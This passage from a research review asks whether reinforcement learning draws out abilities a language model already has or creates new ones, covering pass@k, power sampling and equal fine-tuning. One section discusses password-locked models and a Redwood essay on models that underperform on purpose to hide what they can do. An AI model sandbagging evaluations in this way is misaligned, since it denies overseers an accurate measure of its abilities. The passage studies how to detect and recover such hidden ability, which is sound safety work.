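Some correct answers at large *k* are luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Language models don't guess at random, but a model whose answers vary more is more likely to hit the right one by luck, and base models' answers usually vary more. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counted the different final answers in 16 attempts at an AIME problem. The base model gave 9.4 on average and the trained model 8.0. Luck therefore favours the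 base model at large *k*, which is where it catches up with the trained model.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from valid reasoning by reading the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed the problems that a base model sometimes got right when asked to answer without any working, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Both models therefore had valid solutions to most of the hard problems checked, but the AIME sample is very small.

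It is also hard to decide what counts as a valid solution. The paper prints two AIME solutions as examples of the base model's correct reasoning, selected by hand from 2,048 attempts. In one, the model has to work out how many of 900 residents own all four of a ring, golf clubs, a spade and a bag of candy. It makes two false starts and then reaches the right answer, 73. In the final calculation, however, it adds the four ownership totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the deductions to get 805 instead of 905. The method is sound and a generous marker would accept it, but the answer is right only because the two errors happen to cancel.

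The curves also crossed in programming, where a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. So guessing can't explain the whole pattern, though it may exaggerate the pattern in mathematics. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note that studies that score the reasoning as well as the final answer have been more favourable to reinforcement learning.

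### Sharper sampling from an untrained model

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's better solutions more frequent, better sampling might achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the base model's probability for each complete response to a power α and sampled in proportion to the result. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

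Lowering the temperature, a common setting that makes a model favour its most probable tokens, does something similar but one token at a time. The difference shows up in an example adapted from Karan and Du's. Suppose responses have two tokens, and the model gives "ab" a probability of 0.4 and "ba" and "bb" 0.3 each. The likeliest first token is "b", at 0.6, yet the likeliest response starts with "a". With α = 4, low-temperature sampling weighs the first tokens as

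0.4⁴ : (0.3 + 0.3)⁴,

and picks "a" only 16% of the time. Power sampling weighs them as

0.4⁴ : (0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴),

and picks "a" 61% of the time. It favours a first step that leads to one very likely continuation over a step that leads to many mediocre ones, which could help with problems where an early wrong turn is hard to undo.

Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the method with a Markov chain, a sequence of random revisions. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model. After ten such steps, the model writes the next block. The algorithm uses no information about whether an answer is correct. It generates nearly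 nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They compared this with GRPO training on mathematics problems. The table gives first-try accuracy in percent on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
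| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH500. It did better than GRPO on HumanEval, which is less surprising because the training had covered only mathematics. Its 60-point lead with Phi-3.5-mini comes largely from a GRPO training run that went wrong and left the model worse at programming than before.

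These results are strong evidence about access, since the weights stayed the same and the sampler used no outside help. They also show how much the apparent gain from training depends on the baseline. Low temperature alone recovered 67% of GRPO's gain on MATH500 for one Qwen model and 54% for the other. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 with a different prompt and settings, and found 34.5% before training and 74.4% after. The trained scores in the two studies are almost identical, but the gain is 40 points over Yue and colleagues' baseline and 11 points over Karan and Du's low-temperature baseline.

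Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and harder problems. On MATH-500, power sampling improved on ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which probably explains part of the difference from Karan and Du's result. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. For Qwen3-4B-Base, its accuracy on the 2024 problems was 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 16.7% when the model always took its most probable token. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and more responses never reached an answer.

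The method can only favour solutions to which the base model already gives high probability. These are often right on easier problems but often wrong on AIME, where this base model fails nine times out of ten. On AIME, the checked answers used in reinforcement learning therefore provide information that the base model's probabilities don't.

### How training could reach new problems

Reinforcement learning has a blind spot of its own. For each problem, GRPO scores an attempt *i* by

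*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where *r*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal their average, every score is zero, and the problem has no effect on the weights. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in only 8% of groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand does.

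Cai and colleagues argue that ordinary training rarely extends what a model can solve because the model learns nothing from problems just out of its reach. They gave each of five models 256 tries at every training problem and recorded which try first succeeded. They then chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 tries and ten that it narrowly failed to solve at all, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20, and continued with GRPO. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points.

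So the limit that Yue and colleagues found can be extended. But the teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend it. The result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model can. But sixty worked solutions are very few, and they may mostly have shown the models a way of working. A later section uses excess description length to examine how much a model can learn from so little data.

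The blind spot doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can get better at a problem by training on different ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* agrees, and explains that gains on single steps multiply, as in the earlier ten-step example. The model succeeds at single steps often enough to learn from them, so training on them might raise its success rate per step from 30% to 70%. Its success rate on five-step problems would then rise from 0.24% to 17% without training on any.

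To test this, the study used four invented algebras whose rules the models could not have memorised. In one, each element is a setting of three rotors, written as three letters. Two settings are combined by adding their letters position by position, so ACZ and BBC give BDB. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families trained for 100 steps on 12,800 single operations. The researchers then gave them problems with two to five operations and 128 tries at each. After training, 22.6% of the problems that a base model had never solved met the study's standard for reliable success, which was at least one correct answer in eight tries. On those problems, the trained models succeeded about 60% of the time. Accuracy on the whole problem also correlated with the product of the accuracies on its separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

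This is good evidence that practice on parts can make a longer task reliable, but weaker evidence that the longer task had been out of reach. By the paper's arithmetic, a model with a success rate of 0.24% would solve the problem within 128 tries 27% of the time, and within 1,024 tries 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues would count most such problems as solvable by the base model. The argument is more convincing for longer chains. With ten steps, the success rate before training is about six in a million, so even 1,024 tries would almost always fail, whereas after training 256 tries would almost always succeed. But the study's problems had at most five steps. Rewards were also close to zero when training began, so some of the gain may reflect learning the unfamiliar notation or the required answer format.

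Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had done well before, while Qwen lost little. Training maximises the average reward, which can rise even when a particular skill gets worse.

The length of training may also matter. *ProRL* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite on this side of the debate, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can reason about. In Yue and colleagues' own run, however, pass@256 fell steadily over 450 steps, and they left open whether much larger runs could overtake the base model. The method of training also seems to matter. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model solved more problems at large *k*, but still fewer than the base model.

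### Whether one success in thousands counts

Much of this disagreement is about how rare a success can be before it stops counting. Pass@k sets no natural limit on *k*, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k* even random tokens would contain a proof, as in Harding and Sharadin's example. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose counting only the behaviours that a model can produce in practice, given a limit on sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. They define elicitation as making those behaviours more frequent and creation as changing which behaviours are within reach.

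They start from a standard formula in reinforcement learning. If training maximises reward but pays a penalty β for moving away from the base model, the best possible result gives each response *y* a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β),

where *p*₀ is the base model's probability and *R* the reward. The formula has the same form as one for free energy in physics. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and the base model is right 0.1% of the time. With β = 0.2, the success rate rises to 13%, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 96%. A huge jump in accuracy can thus come from nothing more than reweighting. A response with zero probability stays at zero whatever the reward. The formula describes actual training only loosely, because many runs, including those that Yue and colleagues carried out themselves, leave out the penalty.

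Li and Liu distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | What the base model does | What a gain requires |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour regularly | Examples or rewards that make it more stable |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but within a large number of tries | A way to pick out and reinforce the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Loses its way among the unlikely intermediate steps | Search, rewards for single steps, tools or feedback from an environment |
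| Unsupported | Doesn't produce it at all | New information or a different learning process |

A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time counts as tail reweighting, as do most of the cases that Yue and colleagues describe. A problem it solves once in 2,048 tries counts only if the sampling budget is that large. With 256 tries, the model would usually fail to solve it, and an evaluator would place it further down the table. Li and Liu accept this, and say that the regimes depend on the model, the sampling method and the budget as well as the task. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it provides terms for discussing the dispute but no evidence for either side.

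The third regime is the hardest to apply. A model that needs several unlikely steps in a row has a low probability of success, and an outside observer can't distinguish this from any other rare success. Training on single steps also fits the scheme awkwardly, because it could take a ten-step problem from practically impossible to routine without any search or tools during the longer task.

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is useful to someone who can test its code automatically, but not to someone who wants a single answer and cannot check it. The reason success is rare matters more for the question of what the model represents. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time succeeds once in 1,024 tries. So does a model that always gets nine steps right but can only guess the tenth, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being correct. Pass@k gives both the same score, although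 the first model can do every step and needs to become more reliable, while the second is missing the ability to do one of them. Researchers could tell them apart by testing each step separately with the correct earlier results supplied, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* did for its algebras.

### Borrowing a few words from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the places within a solution where the trained model makes a difference, rather than sampling whole solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025, where first-try accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions with the base and trained models together, comparing the two models' most probable next tokens at each position. If the tokens matched, they sampled from the base model as usual, and if they differed, they used the trained model's most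 probable token.

The base and trained models disagreed at about 4% of positions. Replacing only those tokens raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models. The replacements affected everything after them. The combined solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

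The trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright". When the researchers made the base model begin with the same word, with no other help, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, a rise equal to about 35% of the trained model's gain. The word contains no information about the problem, so this part of the gain almost certainly comes from easier access to existing concepts. The size of this part is less certain, because forcing "Alright, I" instead gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score without a forced opening varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

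The later replacements added another 5.2 points, and they are harder to interpret. The researchers tested whether it helped merely to stop sampling at random in these places by inserting the base model's own most probable token there. This gave 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's particular choices. In a solution of average length, 4% is about 250 tokens, each chosen by a model that is better at the task and has the whole solution so far as input. These tokens may carry part of the solution, like the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues inserted into an earlier checkpoint. The result shows that the base model can write the other 96% of a good solution when the trained model supplies the decisive tokens. It doesn't show whether the base model had what it needed to choose those tokens itself. That depends partly on the model's internal features, which a later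 section covers.

With more tries, the mixed procedure also solved more problems than the trained model did.

| Tries | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up with the trained one at 256 tries, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The mixture's lead over the trained model there is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not quite. Picking one of the two models for each whole solution, in a ratio that gave the same first-try accuracy, solved only 61.5% of the problems. The useful choices a model learns in training can therefore be separated, at least in part, from the loss of variety that comes with them. This also makes a trained model's pass@k weaker evidence of the value of what it learned,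 since a model can make better decisions and still solve no more problems at 256 tries because its attempts resemble one another.

Base models already show many of the habits associated with reasoning models, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when* (Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) concludes that training mainly teaches a model when to use them. Zhang and colleagues' attempts to copy the habits by rule fit this view, because the same word helps or does harm depending on where it comes. Their trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per solution and the base model hardly ever. When they forced the base model to write it after certain headings, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%, and when they combined forced uses of "Wait" with the "Alright" opening, it fell to 0.3%.

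Timing may still be only part of the explanation. In successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were opening words, pauses and the like. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not run, a more direct test that would keep only the trained model's reflective words, where it chose to use them, and compare the result with a rule that inserts the same words equally often.

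## Giving every model the same fine-tuning before comparing scores

A model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has practised the task, including the answer format, which gives it an advantage over its base model that has little to do with reasoning. Researchers can remove this advantage by giving both models the same short fine-tuning on the task before comparing them. If the weaker model catches up, the difference was something a little practice could supply, such as familiarity with the format or easier access to what the model already encoded. If it stays behind, that is evidence of a deeper difference.

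In the earlier formula, accuracy = *s* × *r*, the design relies on fine-tuning to raise *r* to about the same high value in every model without changing *s*. The table shows what can happen when this assumption holds and when it fails. The stronger model has *s* = 0.6 throughout, and fine-tuning raises its *r* from 0.9 to 0.95 and its score from 0.54 to 0.57. The weaker model's score starts at 0.30.

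| The weaker model's problem | *s* | *r* | Its score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor access, which training repairs | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.5 → 0.95 | 0.30 → 0.57 | 0.24 → 0 |
| Missing representation, which training teaches | 0.33 → 0.6 | 0.9 → 0.95 | 0.30 → 0.57 | 0.24 → 0 |
| Missing representation, which training doesn't teach | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.9 → 0.95 | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.26 |
| Poor access, which training doesn't repair | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.5 → 0.52 | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.26 |

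Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model something it lacked, which makes a real difference between models look like poor access. It can also fail to bring out something a model already has, so researchers may wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

### Equal preparation for 56 models

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the same fine-tuning before comparing their scores. They suspected that newer models owed part of their high scores to "training on the test task", which means preparing a model for the kind of task a benchmark tests, rather than training it on the test questions themselves. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data partly by how trial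 models scored on benchmarks.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split the models at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices. To compare the groups at equal computing cost, they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *g*,

where *C* is the amount of computation in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, *g* is the score from guessing, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the newer models' average lead.

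Researchers fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. After this, the newer models no longer led the older ones. As a check, the researchers gave some copies of the older models one pass of task training, which created an artificial lead over the other copies. Fine-tuning all the copies then removed that lead.

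| Groups compared | Test | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without extra task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without extra task training | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. The check shows that the procedure cancels a difference in task training, but not whether that training improves access to what a model already knows or teaches it something new.

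Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence about access because it involves no training. Evaluators usually score ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by taking the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones under this scoring. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by the probability of each option's text cut the lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The weights and questions were the same in both versions, so most of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from being better at multiple-choice questions, not from knowing more.

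The fine-tuning results are also more informative for MMLU than for GSM8K. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the training questions for MMLU are largely reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. They consider this mismatch a defect, but it helps here because practice in reading passages can hardly supply the facts needed for the test. The training data for GSM8K contained about 200 million tokens of mathematics problems, which is little compared with pretraining but plenty for learning school mathematics. The older models may have learned methods from these problems that they previously lacked.

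Fine-tuning also moved the point at which an ability seems to emerge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested older models at several stages of fine-tuning for MMLU and estimated how much pretraining a model needs to do better than guessing.

| Training examples seen | Pretraining needed, in arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

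The requirement fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. Changing the metric had not removed the jump on MMLU. In an earlier abstract, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote that emergence would "largely vanish" after the adjustment. In the published version, they describe it as disappearing gradually as models train on the task. The published wording fits these numbers better because the threshold fell but did not disappear.

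### Later comparisons

Two of the same researchers extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. The average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

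This order reflects something that the models brought from pretraining, not just the fine-tuning, because base models that were better at predicting text before the fine-tuning also tended to score higher after it. The choice of benchmarks probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and those may be the ones where fine-tuning is bad at eliciting a model's abilities. They also describe the result as a measure of a model's potential after adaptation, which is a more cautious claim than that it measures what the model already has.

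Wang and Heckel, from a different group, tested whether the method also closes the gaps that reinforcement learning creates in mathematics. They first had to decide which training to give every model. When they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four collections the solutions came from. With worked solutions, the size of a remaining gap may depend as much on the training data as on the models.

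Their alternative supplies hardly any correct answers. The model first learns the format through reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer. It then practises on the test questions without their answers. For each question it writes 32 solutions, and the training rewards those that end in the most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time. The correct answer will nearly always be the most common, so training towards it can raise accuracy far above 30% even though the model is never given the answer. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, training will reinforce the mistake.

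In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. This gap almost disappeared after all the models received the same fine-tuning. Wang and Heckel also report the following scores for two Llama models with 3 billion parameters.

| Model | MATH500, published | MATH500, after equal training | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after equal training |
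|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |

The gap narrowed mostly because the base model improved. The trained model's scores also fell slightly, perhaps because the published scores came from different test settings. The base model went from 0.6% to 40.5% after training on one correct answer, so its earlier failures almost certainly had causes other than a lack of mathematical knowledge. Memorising the test questions doesn't fully explain the improvement. Several models that Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 scored nearly as well on the other half.

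The base model nearly caught up with the trained models by practising on its own answers. This supports the view that much of the usual gain from reinforcement learning comes from making a model's better answers more frequent. But the shared fine-tuning is itself reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that the base model could match the trained models without further training.

Models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept their lead after every model received the same fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues had found the same exception with repeated sampling, where learning from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve. The two methods have different weaknesses. Lucky guesses can distort pass@k but hardly explain a lead on the first try, while fine-tuning changes the weights and sampling does not. The shared result therefore makes it more likely that a strong teacher's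 solutions add something the base model lacked, although the base model might still catch up with more training.

The finding that task familiarity explains much of the difference between models has therefore held up with more benchmarks, with another training method and in an independent group's work. The evidence comes only from open models of moderate size. The largest base model has 70 billion parameters, and Wang and Heckel's mathematics models have at most 7 billion.

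### Predicting when an ability will appear

Equal fine-tuning can also reveal differences between checkpoints that all score at the level of guessing. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used it to predict when a later model would begin to succeed. They tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model series with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). With ordinary few-shot prompts, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints did little or no better than guessing on any of these tests. After fine-tuning, only the later checkpoints did better than guessing.

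Snell and colleagues described each curve with

accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, *B* is the score before any real improvement, and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. More fine-tuning data moved *E* towards weaker checkpoints, and they modelled this shift as

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, α and *C* are constants that they estimated from the data. To predict when few-shot prompting would start to work, they fitted the formula to the small checkpoints and then set *D* to the number of examples in the prompt.

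The predictions for all four tests fell within 0.1 of the loss at which the larger models began to improve. Snell and colleagues then left out progressively more of the later checkpoints to find how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU, the first model to succeed had used 4.3 times as much pretraining computation as the most advanced model needed for the prediction. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is the least certain, because one prediction failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted across a 1,000-fold increase in computation, but for abilities that had already begun to improve.

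Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the programming problems in APPS. The three Llama 2 models they tested solved at most 0.16% of the problems. From fine-tuning results, they predicted that a model trained in the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model in the series to check this against. The shift itself has better support than the predictions, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found it in older models from several families.

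Two checkpoints with equally poor scores can respond differently to the same fine-tuning, so something relevant to the task must have changed between them while the ordinary score stayed flat. Some of the rise after fine-tuning is trivial, because a model can score 2.6% on GSM8K by always giving the most common training answer. Snell and colleagues allowed for this by letting fine-tuning raise *B* separately. They leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the later checkpoint already had or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have produced.

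The later checkpoint might also simply learn faster. In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave separate copies of each checkpoint four short standard training runs, measured the effect of each run on five abilities, and used these effects to predict how the checkpoint would respond to other training. For Granite-3.1-8B, a model whose results they had not seen when they fixed the method, the typical error of the best version was 0.54, compared with 1.17 for predictions from current scores alone. A checkpoint's readiness to learn therefore varies in ways that its scores don't measure, and a large gain from fine-tuning may come from that readiness instead of a stored ability.

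### Fine-tuning models with a known hidden ability

To test whether fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used its score with the password as the measure of what it could do, then fine-tuned it without the password and measured how much of that performance returned.

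The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise. The locked model had learned to answer MMLU questions badly even though the prompt contained a solved example, so an evaluator who relied on such a prompt would have badly underestimated it.

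Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including abilities locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, provided the demonstrations were not too poor.

Fine-tuning fell short in two cases. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model above Llama's own level, but however many demonstrations the researchers used, it didn't reach the level it had with the password. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, training on the reference explanations left a large gap. The gap almost closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. The locked model therefore had the ability, and the reference explanations were probably hard for it to copy.

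These results help to distinguish recovering an ability from teaching one. Nobody can learn to program from a single solution, so a model that improves greatly after one demonstration must have had most of the ability already. That inference is much weaker if the model improves after training on 600,000 mathematics problems. The amount of training therefore helps to show which of the two happened, and excess description length is one way to measure how much the model learned from it.

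### Why natural failures may be harder to undo

A planted restriction is an easy case in several ways. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses how fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability that a model has. The essay is mainly about models that underperform on purpose, but several of the reasons it gives also apply to models that simply have poor access to an ability.

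When fine-tuning relies on human demonstrations, people may not be able to demonstrate the model's best way of doing a task. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training such an agent to copy a person could make it worse. A failure that occurs on only a few training examples also adds little to the loss, so training may leave it in place. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, cannot reward a strategy that the model never tries.

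Wang and Heckel tested models on diagnosing patients from clinical records. Without the single labelled problem at the start, the voting stage trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, and its accuracy was 25%. The same model did much better when the labelled problem came first. Someone who had tried only the first version could have concluded that the model had little ability to bring out.

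Redwood Research also warns that all password-locked models share an artificial cause of failure, and that tests on them can only show recovery up to a level researchers already know how to reach. The essay still gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to work whatever the cause. If a model fails under conditions only slightly different from those where it succeeds, a small change to the weights should be enough to make it succeed in both.

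That reasoning suits a password-locked model very well. Locking trains the model to perform the task well only when the prompt contains the password. Removing the password requirement restores performance on many problems at once, which would explain why a single demonstration can recover so much of it. The fact that the lock was added to a finished model matters less, because Greenblatt and colleagues found broadly similar results on a simple task with models that had the lock from the start of training.

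Poor access that arises in ordinary training may have no such common cause. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person had tied many facts to the preceding text instead of the person's name. Making one person's facts accessible did little for the next person's, so even fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people did not bring out most of the rest. These biographies are a harder check than a password, because the model can recite them, which proves that it stores the facts, and nobody trained it to withhold them. If a fine-tuning method passed both checks, any gap that remained between two models after using it would be much better evidence that one of them lacks something.

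## Measuring how much training a capability needs

To judge whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or taught a new one, researchers need to know how much the model learned from the training. The number of examples is a poor measure of this, because an example can be anything from a single letter to a page of working, and the model may already predict most of it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring what the model learned in bits of information. A model that already has an ability should need only enough information to identify the task and the form of the answer, while one that lacks it should need much more, because it also has to learn the method or the facts.

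### Training losses as message lengths

The measure relies on an old link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, its loss on that answer is −log₂ *p*, and an ideal code based on the model's predictions uses that many bits to transmit the answer. An answer with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 0.87 takes 0.2 bits.

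Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Bob has the same starting model, the same training procedure and all the questions, but none of the answers. Alice encodes the first answer using the starting model's prediction, and Bob decodes it. Both then train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical, and Alice encodes the second answer using the updated model. Statisticians call this prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential". The length of the whole message is

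MDL = Σ ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and MDL stands for minimum description length. Once Bob has every answer, both can go through the data again without sending anything more, so only losses from the first pass count.

Some of this message is of no use for new questions. If the fully trained model has an average loss of *L* on test examples, *n* new answers would still cost *nL* bits. Subtracting this gives the excess description length,

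EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − *nL* = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*).

EDL is the information the model absorbed from the training data and can use on new examples. Researchers can calculate it from a training log and a test set. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach, which is usually unknown.

Two hypothetical training runs show what EDL adds to a before-and-after comparison. In both, the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.2 bits per example. The first model takes four examples, with losses of 3.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second takes a thousand, and its loss falls linearly.

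| | Four examples | A thousand examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss in the first pass | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Length of the message, in bits | 4.0 | 1,600 |
| Cost of as many new answers, in bits | 0.8 | 200 |
| EDL, in bits | 3.2 | 1,400 |

Dividing EDL by the total improvement of 2.8 bits converts it to a number of examples. The quick run's EDL is about what it would be if the model had stayed at its starting loss for one example and then dropped straight to its final loss. For the slow run, the equivalent is 500 examples.

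Counting bits also changes how some earlier results look. The password-locked models needed far more demonstrations on MMLU than on tasks with long answers, but the two amounts of training differ much less in bits than in examples. A letter from A to D takes only about 2 bits to encode if the model finds all four equally likely, while a program of several hundred tokens can easily take a hundred. Cai and colleagues gave each model only sixty worked solutions, but if each solution has 1,000 tokens and the model's loss averages 0.5 bits per token, together they take 30,000 bits to encode. EDL cannot exceed this total and may be far below it, but the total is large enough that the solutions could have taught the models some mathematics as well as a way of working.

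### What makes the number large or small

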